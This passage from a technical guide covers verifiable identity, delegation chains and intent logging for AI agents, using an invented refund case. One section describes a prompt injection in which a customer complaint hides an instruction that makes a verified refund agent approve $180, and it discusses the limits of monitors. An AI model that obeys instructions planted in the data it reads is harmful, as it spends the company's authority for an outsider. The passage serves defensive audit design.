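A thief needs the private key itself, so eavesdropping on the connection doesn't help. Running costs are moderate if the company already has a way to issue and renew certificates. Service meshes such as Istio, which place a small proxy beside each program, can handle the connections without changes to the agent's code.

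### Signing each request

A signature on each request remains intact when the request passes through a gateway. It also ties the identity to a particular call, which the methods above don't do. *aiAuthZ* (2026) notes that SPIFFE and OAuth bind an identity to a workload, a session or a token, not to each tool call.

*WIMSE Workload-to-Workload Authentication with HTTP Signatures* (Salowey and Sheffer, 2026) describes one method. The refund agent holds a Workload Identity Token, a short document in which the company's identity server links the agent's name to its public key. For each request, the agent signs the HTTP method, the path and query, the token, and a hash of the body. The signature also covers the intended recipient, an expiry time a few minutes away, and a nonce (a random number used only once). If a proxy changed $180 to $1,800, the payments server would compute a different hash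 for the body and reject the request.

A proxy can still change headers that the signature doesn't cover. For example, the method doesn't require a signature over MCP's `Mcp-Name` header, so the payments server should log the tool's name from the signed body.

The proxy could also capture the whole signed request and send it again. The nonce is meant to prevent this, but Salowey and Sheffer don't require receivers to remember nonces or to share their lists of them. If the company runs three copies of the payments server with separate lists, a replay sent to a different copy could succeed until the signature expires. The customer would get another $180, and the log would show two properly signed refunds. The company could share one list among the copies, or have the payments server refuse a second refund for the same order.

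Cao and Arango Gutierrez (2026), in *Agent Identity Protocol*, propose a method specifically for tool calls. A company registers each agent's public key in a registry, and the agent signs a small token for every call with its ID, the tool's name, a hash of the arguments, a nonce and the time. A proxy in front of the tools then makes five checks:

1. The request has a token.
2. The registry lists the agent as active.
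3. The signature matches the registered key.
4. The proxy hasn't seen the nonce in at least the last 600 seconds.
5. The time is no more than 300 seconds in the past or 30 seconds in the future.

The registry also stores a readable name for each agent, and the draft labels that name as not authenticated. The refund's new log entry likewise separates authenticated from unauthenticated information.

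The draft's token doesn't name its intended recipient. If two proxies serve the same agent and don't share their nonces, someone could replay a token from one at the other within five minutes. The draft's log record contains a hash of the arguments, not the arguments themselves, so confirming that a refund was for $180 requires the original request.

With either method, the identity server or registry confirms the link between the name and the key. A thief who captures a single signed request can at most repeat it for a few minutes, but one who steals the private key can sign anything until the Workload Identity Token expires (under the WIMSE method) or the company revokes the agent (under the other method). Cao and Arango Gutierrez allow up to 60 seconds for a revocation to reach every proxy.

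Signing and verifying reportedly take under a millisecond. Most of the difficulty is in changing every caller and every receiver, and in relying on young software. In October 2026, Campbell and colleagues listed certificates in this style as widely used, while the Workload Identity Token was in beta in SPIFFE and at the alpha or research stage elsewhere. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) surveyed more than 1,900 indexed MCP servers and reports that 99.4% had no cryptographic identity checks, message signing or replay protection. Sharif was arguing for new standards, and many of those servers may be hobby projects, but a company probably can't expect MCP servers to support signing by default.

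### Identities from a login provider

Many companies pay a provider to handle employee logins, and some providers now offer identities for agents as well. The company registers the refund agent in the provider's directory, and the agent uses its own credentials to get tokens from the provider. The provider verifies that whoever requests a token holds those credentials, but it relies on the company's administrators to vouch that the credentials belong to the refund agent.

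Auth0 adds an `agent_id` to its log when it issues a token to a client that the company has linked to an agent. That entry shows that the refund agent got a token at 14:00, but not that it refunded order 4471 at 14:02. If the agent uses one token for fifty refunds, Auth0's log may have only one entry for all of them. The payments server still has to log each refund itself, with the client's identity and the token's ID, if it has one, so that an investigator can match the two logs.

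Microsoft's equivalent is Entra Agent ID. In April 2026, when the product was in preview, Microsoft's list of known issues included a serious problem for attribution. The audit logs didn't distinguish agents from other identities. They recorded an agent's actions under a service principal, Entra's general term for a program's account, or under a user if the agent had its own user account. To learn that the actor was an agent, an investigator had to look up each object ID in the directory or find the matching entry in the sign-in logs. Although the identity was verified, someone reading the audit log could still mistake the refund agent for an employee.

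Product coverage was also incomplete. Agents built in Copilot Studio could use an Agent ID to connect to the channels where people chat with them, but not to authenticate to connectors or tools. A refund agent built there would have had an Agent ID, but the payments server would not have received it.

A thief can use a stolen access token only until it expires, but can use a stolen long-lived secret to get new tokens until someone notices. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an antipattern partly for this reason and partly because a key doesn't identify who is using it. Using a hosted provider is probably the easiest method for a small company, because the provider runs the servers. But the company then depends on the provider for its logs and has to accept the provider's limits.

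### Product, version, instance or session

With any of these methods, the company has to decide what counts as one actor.

| Unit | Example | What the name alone leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agent product | `refund-agent` | Which version acted, and which running copy |
| Deployed version | `refund-agent`, build 214 | Which running copy acted |
| Running instance | `refund-agent`, build 214, copy 3 | Which case the copy was handling |
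| Single session | `refund-agent`, build 214, copy 3, case 88017 | Which step of the case led to the action |

Access rules work best with the product name, which stays the same across releases. If the identifier included the build number, someone would have to update the payments server's rules with every release. Kasselman and colleagues give each agent one identifier and expect it to remain stable, since permissions and audit records both refer to it. Sharif instead gives each instance of an agent its own identity. This is better for an investigation, because if one of five copies has been compromised, the company needs to know which refunds came from it.

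I would give the product a stable verified identifier and log the version, instance and session in separate fields. With SPIRE, the certificate's serial number may not be enough to tell copies apart. Its daemon caches certificates by registration, so two copies on one machine that match the same registration can receive the same certificate. The log would then need an instance name from the platform, such as the name Kubernetes gives each running copy.

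A separate identity for every session would be the most precise, but it is often impractical. In the Entra preview, a platform from another company could have only 250 active agent identities per blueprint, the template from which it creates them. A support team with a session for each of 300 open complaints would exceed that limit. Attempts to create several related objects in quick succession could also fail for several minutes. Adding a session ID to the log takes much less work, but the agent's own software usually supplies the ID, so the log should mark it as such.

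Some agents need a more specific identity than the product name. Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the same program runs under several names, such as `summarizer-hr` and `summarizer-tech`, each with access to different documents. "The summarizer read the file" would be a poor log entry there, because it doesn't show whether the file was read by the one summarizer that should have had access.

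### Hashing the configuration

A version label like "build 214" is only accurate if people remember to change it. Hill, in *When your agent does something bad*, describes how an agent called `support-agent-v2` can get a new model and a new prompt and still be called `support-agent-v2`. Hill suggests computing the label from whatever determines the agent's behaviour: the container image, the harness (the ordinary code that runs the model and carries out its tool calls), the system prompt, the model's identifier and the settings. Tool definitions belong on the list too, since they affect what the model chooses to do. For the refund agent, the input might be:

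```
{"harness": "4.1.0",
 "image": "sha256:9f2c...",
 "model": "vendor-model-2026-10-01",
 "prompt": "sha256:77ab...",
 "settings": "sha256:03de...",
 "tools": "sha256:c1f0..."}
```

The company computes a SHA-256 hash of this text and records the hash with every refund. Any edit to the prompt produces a different hash. The fields need a fixed order and format, or the same configuration will produce two hashes. The company also has to keep the original files, because nobody can recover a prompt from its hash.

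The line for the model is the weak point because most companies use a hosted model and can hash only its name, not the model file. If the provider changes the weights, the safety filters or the serving software behind that name, the agent may behave differently while the hash stays the same. Suppose such a change makes the refund agent start approving doubtful claims on a Tuesday. An investigator who compares Monday's hash with Tuesday's would find no difference and might wrongly rule out the model.

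The company can partly remedy this by choosing a dated model version if the provider offers one, logging any version information that comes back with each response, and running the same twenty test complaints every day to see whether the decisions shift. A shift suggests that something changed, though a change could also leave those decisions the same. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can hash the weights directly.

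The hash also misses changes outside the agent. A remote tool can start returning different data while its description stays the same, and the agent's stored memories or the documents it retrieves may change every day.

The deployment system should compute the hash before the agent starts. If the refund agent calculates its own hash and sends it with the request, the hash is just another caller-supplied name, and a modified agent could send the old value. SPIRE can check the container image's digest before it issues a credential, according to *AI Identity*, but that doesn't cover a prompt that the agent loads from a database afterwards. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) notes that SPIFFE identities describe workloads and leave out attributes specific to agents, and suggests extending attestation to cover them.

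### Several agents in one process

Everything so far assumes that the orchestrator and the refund agent are separate programs. In many agent frameworks, they are two objects in the same Python process, with different prompts but shared credentials. SPIRE identifies the process that calls it, so it would give both agents the same certificate. Sharif makes a related criticism of OAuth, which identifies the registered client rather than the agent making decisions inside it.

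The most reliable remedy is to run the agents as separate processes. The operating system can then keep their keys apart, and the payments server can verify which agent is calling. The processes must also differ in some property that the platform checks, because two processes with the same user account, service account and container image would match the same registration and get the same name. Separate processes use more memory and make the system harder to deploy, and the agents have to pass messages over a connection instead of calling each other's functions.

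A simpler option is to keep one process but give each agent its own credential. In normal operation, the log will show the right agent. But code running in that process can generally read everything in its memory, so an intruder who takes over the orchestrator can also use the refund agent's credential. Separate credentials are therefore enough to identify which agent made a mistake, but not to resolve a dispute about a break-in.

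The company can also let the agents share one credential and have the harness label each call. The harness tracks which agent is running, so it can attach `refund-agent` to a tool call without relying on the model. The payments server should log the process's identity as verified and the label as reported by the harness. A prompt can't change the label unless the model can run code in the harness's process, for example through a Python tool that runs there. Kasselman and colleagues require that the model never have access to the agent's credentials, since an attacker could otherwise get the model to reveal them. The code that sets the label needs the same protection.

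Red Hat's demonstration combines several of these ideas. One program, `agent-service`, uses a single certificate to make calls for several named agents. The login server signs a separate token that contains the agent's name. As Red Hat notes, a compromised service can't forge that token, but it could misuse tokens it has already received for any of the agents. Red Hat's setup can also give an agent its own SPIFFE identity where the deployment allows it.

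For the refund system, I would run the refund agent in its own process, because it can spend money. Harness labels are probably good enough for agents that only look up order histories or draft replies.

### When injected text steers a verified agent

Suppose the customer's complaint about order 4471 contains a hidden instruction for any AI system that reads it to approve a $180 refund. The orchestrator passes the complaint on, the model follows the instruction, and the refund agent signs the request with its own key. Every check succeeds, and the log entry correctly names the refund agent. The entry would look the same if the agent had weighed the complaint properly and decided the customer was owed $180.

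This is prompt injection, in which text that a model reads as data changes what it does. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a form of the confused deputy problem, where a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The customer can't issue refunds, but can write text that an agent that can issue them will read. A list of permitted tools would stop the agent from deleting the order database, but it wouldn't stop this refund, because issuing refunds is the agent's job.

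Comparing an agent's behaviour with its assigned task can catch some of these cases. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) tests a monitor called AEGIS that does this for agents on scientific computing clusters. At its one-second setting, its median detection time was under a second. The monitor could detect one coordinated attack only by comparing several agents, because each agent's session looked normal by itself. A single $180 refund to a real customer would be harder to flag, because it resembles hundreds of legitimate ones.

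An investigator who suspects injection therefore has to read the agent's inputs. Hill recommends storing the prompt that a parent agent gives each sub-agent, because an injected instruction is often visible only there.

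## Recording on whose behalf a component acted

The log entry for order 4471 now names a verified actor, the refund agent. It doesn't show that the orchestrator assigned the case or that the support employee started it. An investigator needs all three names, because the employee might have opened a case for a friend, the orchestrator might have misread the complaint, or the refund agent might have chosen the wrong amount.

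### Impersonation and delegation

Under impersonation, an agent uses a credential that names only the person, so the receiving service cannot distinguish the agent from the person. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the credential names both the agent and the person. This distinction comes from *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues wrote in 2020 for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body.

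Impersonation is common on consumer websites. Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026) describes agents that collect a customer's password and one-time code and sign in as the customer. The site's logs then show only the customer.

Developers choose impersonation because it works with existing software. A payments server with a single "user" field needs no changes, and the employee's usual permissions apply. Delegation requires the login server and the payments server to handle a second name, but it lets the company give the agent less power than the employee. For example, the company could let the employee refund up to $500 by hand but cap agents acting for that employee at $200. With impersonation it couldn't enforce the lower cap, because requests for both kinds of refund would carry the same name.

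### Token exchange for order 4471

In token exchange, a component takes the token it received to the company's login server and gets a new one for the next component in the chain. When the employee logs in, the orchestrator receives this token (real tokens also have an expiry time and a list of permissions):

```
{"iss": "https://login.shop.example",
 "jti": "tok-a",
 "sub": "employee-2291",
 "aud": "spiffe://shop.example/support/orchestrator"}
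```

The `iss` field names the server that issued the token, `jti` is the token's own ID, `sub` is the subject (the person whose authority it carries), and `aud` is the component that may accept it. The orchestrator exchanges this token for one that the refund agent can accept:

```
{"iss": "https://login.shop.example",
 "jti": "tok-b",
 "sub": "employee-2291",
 "aud": "spiffe://shop.example/payments/refund-agent",
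 "act": {"sub": "spiffe://shop.example/support/orchestrator"}}
```

The subject is still the employee, and the new `act` field names the acting party. The refund agent now needs a token for the payments server, so it sends the login server this request:

```
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: login.shop.example
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
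&audience=https://payments.shop.example
&subject_token=TOK_B
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
&actor_token=REFUND_AGENT_CREDENTIAL
&actor_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
```

(The line breaks in the body are only for readability.) The `subject_token` shows whose authority the refund agent wants to use, and the `actor_token` proves which component is asking. The login server checks both and returns:

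```
{"iss": "https://login.shop.example",
 "jti": "tok-c",
 "sub": "employee-2291",
 "aud": "https://payments.shop.example",
 "act": {
   "sub": "spiffe://shop.example/payments/refund-agent",
   "act": {"sub": "spiffe://shop.example/support/orchestrator"}}}
```

The outermost `act` is the current actor, and earlier actors sit inside it, with the oldest deepest. Before paying, the payments server should check that the current actor matches the certificate on the connection. It can then write the whole chain to the log:

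```
{"time": "2026-12-01T14:02:11Z", "tool": "issue_refund",
 "order": "4471", "amount_usd": 180, "status": "paid",
 "actor": {
   "id": "spiffe://shop.example/payments/refund-agent",
   "method": "mutual-tls",
   "credential_id": "5b19c4e07a"},
 "on_behalf_of": "employee-2291",
 "delegation_chain": [
   "employee-2291",
   "spiffe://shop.example/support/orchestrator",
   "spiffe://shop.example/payments/refund-agent",
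   "spiffe://shop.example/payments/server"],
 "chain_source": {"issuer": "https://login.shop.example",
                  "token_id": "tok-c"},
 "unverified": {"client_name": "refund-agent"}}
```

The payments server adds itself to the end of the chain because it carried out the refund. The `chain_source` field lets an investigator find the login server's own record of the exchange.

Under RFC 8693, the payments server must consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor when it makes access decisions. The earlier actors nested in the token are informational. The server can therefore refuse a refund because the refund agent lacks permission, but not because the orchestrator is one of the earlier actors. Auditors can still use the earlier actors' names.

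The reliability of those names depends on the login server. It signs the whole token, so the refund agent can't remove the orchestrator from it. But the orchestrator hasn't signed anything in `tok-c`. Its name is there because the login server authenticated it earlier and copied the name into the new token. The standard describes nesting as a way to express a chain but doesn't require a server to preserve one. It also makes the `actor_token` optional, and a login server that receives none may issue a token naming only the employee. The simplest way to check which names are kept is to run one refund and read the token that reaches the payments server.

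A valid chain can still name the wrong employee. The refund agent handles many cases at once and holds a token for each. If a bug makes it exchange the token from case 88016 while working on case 88017, the login server will receive two valid credentials and record the wrong employee as the subject. The payments server would catch this error if the token included the case number and the server compared it with the order.

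Even the right employee's name isn't evidence that anyone approved the $180, so the company still needs a separate record of approvals.

### Forwarding a token unchanged

Suppose the orchestrator gets a token for the payments server and hands it to the refund agent. The token has a valid signature, is intended for the payments server, and names the employee as subject and the orchestrator as actor. A server that checks only the token will log that the orchestrator issued the refund and will not record the refund agent.

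Forwarding the employee's login token can produce a more misleading result. If the refund agent exchanges that token correctly, the new token may name the employee and the refund agent but not the orchestrator. The employee then appears in the log to have instructed the refund agent directly, with no sign in the entry that the orchestrator is missing. A login server can prevent this by refusing to exchange a token whose `aud` field names a different component from the one presenting it.

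Developers forward tokens because it avoids a call to the login server at every hop and works on the first try. MCP bans passing callers' tokens to another service, but that doesn't stop two agents inside one company from sharing one. A better defence is to tie each token to its holder's private key, for example with the DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) standard. The holder must then sign every request with that key, so an agent without the key can't use a forwarded token. A service can also reject forwarded tokens by checking that the token's current actor matches the connection's certificate.

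### Attribution completeness for 1,000 invented refunds

The counts below are invented and describe 1,000 logged refunds, all with the same true chain of four: the payments server, the refund agent, the orchestrator and an employee. Depth is the length of the unbroken chain starting at the payments server.

| Verified names in the entry | Refunds | Depth | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0 | Several servers write to the log under one account |
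| Payments server only | 110 | 1 | The agents share a service account |
| Payments server and refund agent | 430 | 2 | The refund agent requests a token for itself, without a subject token |
| Payments server, refund agent and employee | 30 | 2 | The orchestrator forwards the employee's token |
| Payments server, refund agent and orchestrator | 80 | 3 | The orchestrator uses its own credential instead of the employee's session |
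| All four | 310 | 4 | Every component exchanges its token |

The payments server is named in 960 entries and the refund agent in 850, so a dashboard that tracked only "agent identified" would show 85%. Attribution completeness, the share of actions with the whole chain preserved, is 310 / 1,000, or 31%. The average chain depth is:

(40 × 0 + 110 × 1 + 430 × 2 + 30 × 2 + 80 × 3 + 310 × 4) / 1,000 = 2.51

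The best place to start is the 430 refunds for which the refund agent requested a token in its own name. If the company made the agent include the orchestrator's token in those requests, and that token named the employee, completeness would rise to 74% and average depth to 3.37. Repairing the 30 forwarded tokens would add only three percentage points to completeness, though those entries are the most likely to mislead someone.

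The company should also weight the result by dollar amount. If most of the 310 complete chains are for $10 refunds, the 31% figure overstates how well the company can explain its larger payments.

### Proposals that record more than the chain

Nested actor claims show who passed authority to whom, but very little about what each party asked for. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes recording more of what the user authorised. It extends OAuth and its login layer, OpenID Connect, with a token that identifies the user, another that identifies the agent, and a delegation token that refers to both and limits what the agent may do. For the refund, the delegation token could record that employee 2291 authorised the orchestrator to settle complaints with refunds of up to $200 until 17:00. An investigator could then check the $180 payment against those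 terms. The paper also suggests translating instructions in ordinary language into access rules that people can review. These rules need checking because an instruction such as "be generous with this customer" has no obvious dollar limit.

A group of drafts written for SPICE, an IETF working group on digital credentials, adds signatures by the agents themselves. An actor chain lists the agents that received authority, and a separate registry stores each agent's signature. A companion intent chain covers the content that agents passed on. *Cryptographically Verifiable Intent Chain for AI Agent Content Provenance* (Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) uses a dispute to show why the intent chain is needed. One agent produces a harmful instruction, a safety filter misses it, and a second agent acts on it. The first agent's operator then claims that the filter must have inserted the instruction.

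To settle such a dispute, every agent and filter signs a hash of its input and a hash of its output. Each step's output hash must equal the next step's input hash. The signed entries go into a registry under a session ID that stays the same through every token exchange. The token carries only a Merkle root, a single hash computed from all the entries, so changing any entry changes the root.

In the refund case, this could show whether the orchestrator told the refund agent to pay $180 or something altered the message on the way. It wouldn't explain why the orchestrator gave that instruction. Despite its name, an intent chain doesn't consist of intent records, which describe an action before it runs.

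The rule that hashes must match also suits a simple pipeline better than an agent that reads from several sources. The refund agent reads the orchestrator's message and probably looks up the order history. If it hashes everything it read, the result won't match the hash of the orchestrator's output, but if it hashes only the message, the order history goes unrecorded.

Investigators also need the token that holds the root, which someone has to archive separately because Krishnan and colleagues keep tokens out of the registry. They must then rebuild the root from only the entries that existed when the login server issued that token, because any later entry, even an honest one, changes the root.

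Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, take a broader approach and have every party write records of its own. They propose four types:

- Interaction records cover prompts, replies, approvals and refusals.
- Action records cover what happened at the tool or service.
- Delegation records cover who gave authority to whom, and with what limits.
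- Authorization transition records cover changes in permission, such as an approval or a revocation.

All four share a trace ID, and each points to the event before it. When the orchestrator assigns the refund, its delegation record might be:

```
{"event_id": "del-12", "trace_id": "case-88017",
 "parent_id": "int-3", "type": "delegation",
 "timestamp": "2026-12-01T14:01:40Z",
 "delegator": {"type": "agent", "id": "orchestrator"},
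 "delegatee": {"type": "agent", "id": "refund-agent"},
 "scope": ["refunds.create"],
 "constraints": {"expires_at": "2026-12-01T14:30:00Z"}}
```

Adding interaction and authorization records would fill a gap in the token-based log. An investigator could see that the employee asked at 14:00 for the complaint to be settled, that the orchestrator delegated the task at 14:01, and whether a supervisor approved the amount before 14:02. Kühlewind and Birkholz also require the payments server to record the request it observed rather than the agent's account of it.

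The draft's weak point is that it has two versions of the chain. The signed token holds the nested claims, while request headers and log records carry a plain list of names. The draft leaves the method for reconciling them to future work. Until someone defines that method, a log that copies the list from a header has the same problem as one that copies `X-Agent-ID`.

The draft's text makes the user the subject of every token in a run, but its sample token has the agent as the subject and lists the user only in the plain chain. Kühlewind and Birkholz label the field names and encodings as placeholders, so developers shouldn't copy the sample unchanged.

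Neither IETF proposal is a standard. The OAuth working group is reconsidering some old assumptions because of agents, and held a series of online meetings about them in September 2026. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, cautions that a proposal being on the group's agenda doesn't mean the group has accepted it. A company that needs a log now can use nested actor claims and write its own delegation records alongside them.

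### The AUDIT session at IETF 127

Kühlewind and Birkholz want the IETF to form a working group for this kind of auditing, called AUDIT. In May 2026, Kühlewind requested an exploratory session (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026), which the IETF declined on 6 July. In the mailing-list thread *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (2026), Thomas Fossati objected early on that the proposal overlapped considerably with existing groups, including WIMSE and OAuth.

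The topic had its session in November at IETF 127 in San Francisco. This was a "Birds of a Feather" meeting, where participants consider whether a subject deserves a working group. The agenda began with scope, related work and Kühlewind's overview of privacy and the difference between logging and auditing. It then listed three use cases: end users, companies setting up cloud services, and the auditing of audio and text. Next came half an hour of open discussion on the scope and proposed charter, then ten minutes for the chairs' questions to the room. It is unclear whether the participants supported forming a group. The session couldn't turn the architecture draft into a standard, and its rules excluded presentations of draft solutions.

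Identifying agents was a recurring theme at the wider meeting, according to *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026). Flanagan came away worried about the privacy of the people behind the agents. A website can already learn that someone looked at flights. A record of delegated intent could also reveal that this person has a medical condition the flight must accommodate, a fixed budget, and a job interview that their current employer doesn't know about. If several services can link an agent's actions to one another and to a person, they could build a profile more revealing than a browsing history.

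Flanagan argues that a service often doesn't need the person's name, because it can check that an agent has authority for an action without learning who granted it. This is a good reason not to put `employee-2291` in every message, but a weaker reason not to record it at all, because the company can't investigate order 4471 properly without knowing which employee started the case.

Kühlewind and Birkholz accept much of the concern in their draft, noting that a chain sent to another organisation reveals who took part, roughly how large the workflow was, and how its steps fitted together. One of their remedies is to replace the chain at the boundary with an opaque identifier. The payment provider would receive something like `ref-c81e`, and only the company could connect it to the employee and the two agents. The provider could still report a suspicious refund by quoting the identifier. This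 works as long as the company keeps the mapping and is willing to look up the identifier, but data protection law may limit how long the mapping can be kept.

### Chains that cross organisations

Kühlewind and Birkholz give an example of why one company's log may not be enough. A user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Any of the three agents could have caused the mistake, and each belongs to an organisation that would prefer to blame another.

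The organisations first have to agree on whose login server, or identity provider, can vouch for whom. One approach is a draft called the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG. Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance* (2026) describes a commercial gateway that uses it. For the refund, the process would have two steps:

1. The payments server exchanges its incoming token at the company's identity provider for a signed assertion addressed to the payment provider.
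2. The payment provider's authorization server checks the assertion and issues its own access token.

The company's identity provider is then the authority on who the employee and the agent are, and the payment provider decides what they may do in its system. The assertion names both the person and the agent. The payment provider must already support the method and trust the company's identity provider. The company should also check that the orchestrator's name reaches the payment provider.

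The principal can also change at the company's boundary. Inside the company, the principal is the employee, but to the payment provider it is the company, which owns the account and will bear the loss. The provider therefore needs evidence that the company authorised the refund, and may not need the employee's name.

Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports an assessment of public digital identity systems by Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank. Eichholtzer rated them strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, only partly able to establish on whose behalf an agent acts, and weak at proving that someone may represent a company. A way to check that a specific action falls within an agent's authority was still "to be built". Eichholtzer recommends that every grant of authority record the permitted acts,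 their limits, and whether the recipient may delegate further. Recording whether delegation is allowed would help in the refund log, because `tok-b` doesn't show whether the employee meant the orchestrator to involve another agent.

There may be no shared identity provider if the customer's own assistant requests the refund. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* (2026) describes how Cloudflare, which runs security services for websites, illustrates this with a human assistant called Ezra who runs errands for four clients. A store can't prove which client authorised a disputed purchase, because it dealt only with Ezra. If one client guesses passwords through Ezra, a bank can only ban Ezra, which shuts out the other three. Verifying Ezra's identity more carefully wouldn't help either business, because each needs to tell the clients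 apart. An account number or a stable pseudonym may do this as well as a name.

The operator of the orchestration layer is the most natural party to keep the records connected, as someone must, because it receives the original request, divides the work and can attach the same trace ID to every part. In the flight example, this is the operator of the user's agent. But this operator doesn't control how the airline labels its records, and it has its own reputation to protect. Kühlewind and Birkholz avoid a central record-keeper by having every party use shared identifiers. They want each side to be able to interpret a crossing without access to the other side's systems. This goal conflicts somewhat with hiding the chain behind an opaque identifier, and the draft doesn't specify how much detail should cross.

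Older systems can also interrupt the chain. In an IETF mailing-list discussion of the AUDIT proposal, Sweeney (2026) asked for guidance on how to continue a chain when one hop uses cookies, API keys or custom session tokens. If the payment provider accepts only an API key, there is nowhere to put the nested actors. The payments server then has to save the provider's transaction number next to its own copy of the chain.

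Even a modern service can refuse to record what happened on its side or to share the record. Kühlewind and Birkholz say their architecture doesn't solve this, so companies would have to address it in their contracts. There is no agreed minimum for those contracts yet. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) reports that NIST, the US standards agency, received around 650 responses to its call for input and is still looking for baseline requirements for identifying agents and establishing delegation.

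## Recording the intended action before it runs

The log entry for order 4471 now names everyone in the delegation chain, but the payments server still writes it only after the payment provider replies. If the server crashes after the provider sends the $180 but before writing the entry, the customer has the money and the audit log has no record of the refund. To prevent this, the server can store an intent record, an entry describing the action it is about to take, before it contacts the provider.

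### Write-ahead logging

Databases have used write-ahead logging for decades, which means they record a change before making it. To move $50 from one account to another, for example, a bank's database first writes a description of both changes to a log on disk, and only then changes the balances. If the power fails halfway through, the database reads the log when it restarts and either finishes the transfer or reverses the part that happened.

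*LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, explains why the method doesn't carry over directly to agents. A database transaction has a fixed format, and the database can redo and undo it. An agent's action, by contrast, can be any program the model writes, and it can change systems the agent doesn't control. Nobody can unsend an email, and the company can't get the $180 back by restoring an old copy of its own database.

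Other standard ways to recover from a crash have similar problems. One is to keep a list of commands that a replacement machine can replay from the beginning, but replaying the refund agent's commands would pay every customer again. Another is to save snapshots of the whole system, but the company can't take a snapshot of the payment provider. Workflow tools such as Temporal and Restate come closer to solving the problem, because they save the result of each unpredictable step and reuse it after a restart. However, the developer has to define the steps in advance, with a way to compensate for each, whereas an agent's model chooses each step as it runs. A company whose refunds always follow the same few steps could still use such a tool for the payment and leave only the decision to the agent.

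So an agent system can copy the order of events from databases, but not the automatic undo.

### The order of steps for one refund

For order 4471, the steps would be:

1. **Propose.** The refund agent sends the tool call, with the order number and the amount.
2. **Store.** The payments server authenticates the agent, writes the intent record, and waits for the log to confirm that it has stored the record durably.
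3. **Decide.** The server checks the company's rules, asks a supervisor if necessary, and records the decision.
4. **Execute.** The server sends the payment request to the provider, along with the intent record's ID.
5. **Record the result.** The server writes an outcome record with the same ID.

Shortened, the three entries look like this:

```
{"type": "intent", "intent_id": "int-7f20",
 "time": "2026-12-01T14:01:52Z",
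 "actor": "spiffe://shop.example/payments/refund-agent",
 "tool": "issue_refund",
 "arguments": {"order": "4471", "amount_usd": 180}}

{"type": "decision", "intent_id": "int-7f20",
 "time": "2026-12-01T14:02:09Z",
 "result": "allow", "approved_by": "supervisor-118"}

{"type": "outcome", "intent_id": "int-7f20",
 "time": "2026-12-01T14:02:11Z",
 "status": "paid", "provider_ref": "rf-90312"}
```

The decision entry also records the approval that was missing from the company's original log, so an auditor can now check whether the rule about refunds over $100 was followed.

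"Durably" means that the record survives a crash. When a program writes a line to a file, the operating system may hold it in memory for a while, where a power cut would erase it. Balakrishnan and colleagues built three versions of their log. The first keeps entries in memory and is not durable. The second uses SQLite, a small database on the same machine, and survives a restart but not the permanent loss of the machine. The third stores entries in a remote database, so it is the only one that would still have the intent record if the payments server's disk failed during the refund.

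If the system stores each proposal before deciding on it, the log also includes refused proposals. The table compares the two kinds of log, assuming the first has no separate code for logging refusals.

| What happens | Log written only afterwards | Log with intent records |
|---|---|---|
| The server crashes just before contacting the provider | Nothing | An intent and a decision |
| The server crashes just after the provider pays | Nothing | An intent and a decision |
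| A rule blocks a $240 refund | Nothing | An intent for $240 and a refusal |
| The supervisor never answers | Nothing | An intent |
| The refund succeeds | One entry | An intent, a decision and an outcome |

The two crashes look the same even in the better log. An investigator who finds an intent without an outcome knows which refund to ask the provider about, but not whether the money moved.

Recording every proposal also lets an intruder flood the log. The server should therefore authenticate callers and limit their request rates before it writes full intent records, and keep a shorter record of the requests it rejects.

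### How LogAct makes the log part of the agent

Most agents run in a loop that returns the result of each action to the model before it chooses the next one. A developer can add a logging step to this loop, but a bug or a shortcut can skip it. In LogAct, the code that carries out actions takes its instructions from the log, so an action has to be in the log before it can run.

The system splits an agent into four kinds of component. They communicate through a shared log called the AgentBus, and each entry has a type:

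| Component | What it does | Entries it reads | Entries it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Calls the model and extracts the proposed action | Messages, results, refusals | Model output, intentions |
| Voter | Judges a proposed action | Intentions, and optionally model output and other votes | Votes |
| Decider | Counts the votes | Votes | Commits (approvals), aborts (refusals) |
| Executor | Carries out approved actions | Commits | Results |

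People and other agents can add messages to the log, and administrators can add policy entries that change how the voters and the decider behave. For example, an administrator can require one vote, require two types of voter to agree, or let every action through without a vote. Because the log includes these changes, an investigator can find out which approval rule applied when the agent paid a refund.

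The AgentBus enforces permissions by entry type. The executor can write results but not votes or commits, so it can't approve its own actions. An investigator who sees a commit therefore knows that something with the decider's permissions wrote it, but not necessarily which component. In the paper's pseudocode, an entry has a position, a clock time and its contents, with no separate field for the writer's identity. If three voters can all write votes, the entry type doesn't show which one approved the refund. A company that adopts this design should therefore add the writer's verified identity to each entry.

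The executor also needs to be physically separate from the other components, because it runs code that a model wrote. Balakrishnan and colleagues put it in a sandbox that can access the systems it works on but not the machines that run the voters and the decider. Voters that use a language model normally can't access the systems the executor works on, since text planted there could influence their votes.

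### Consistency and safety

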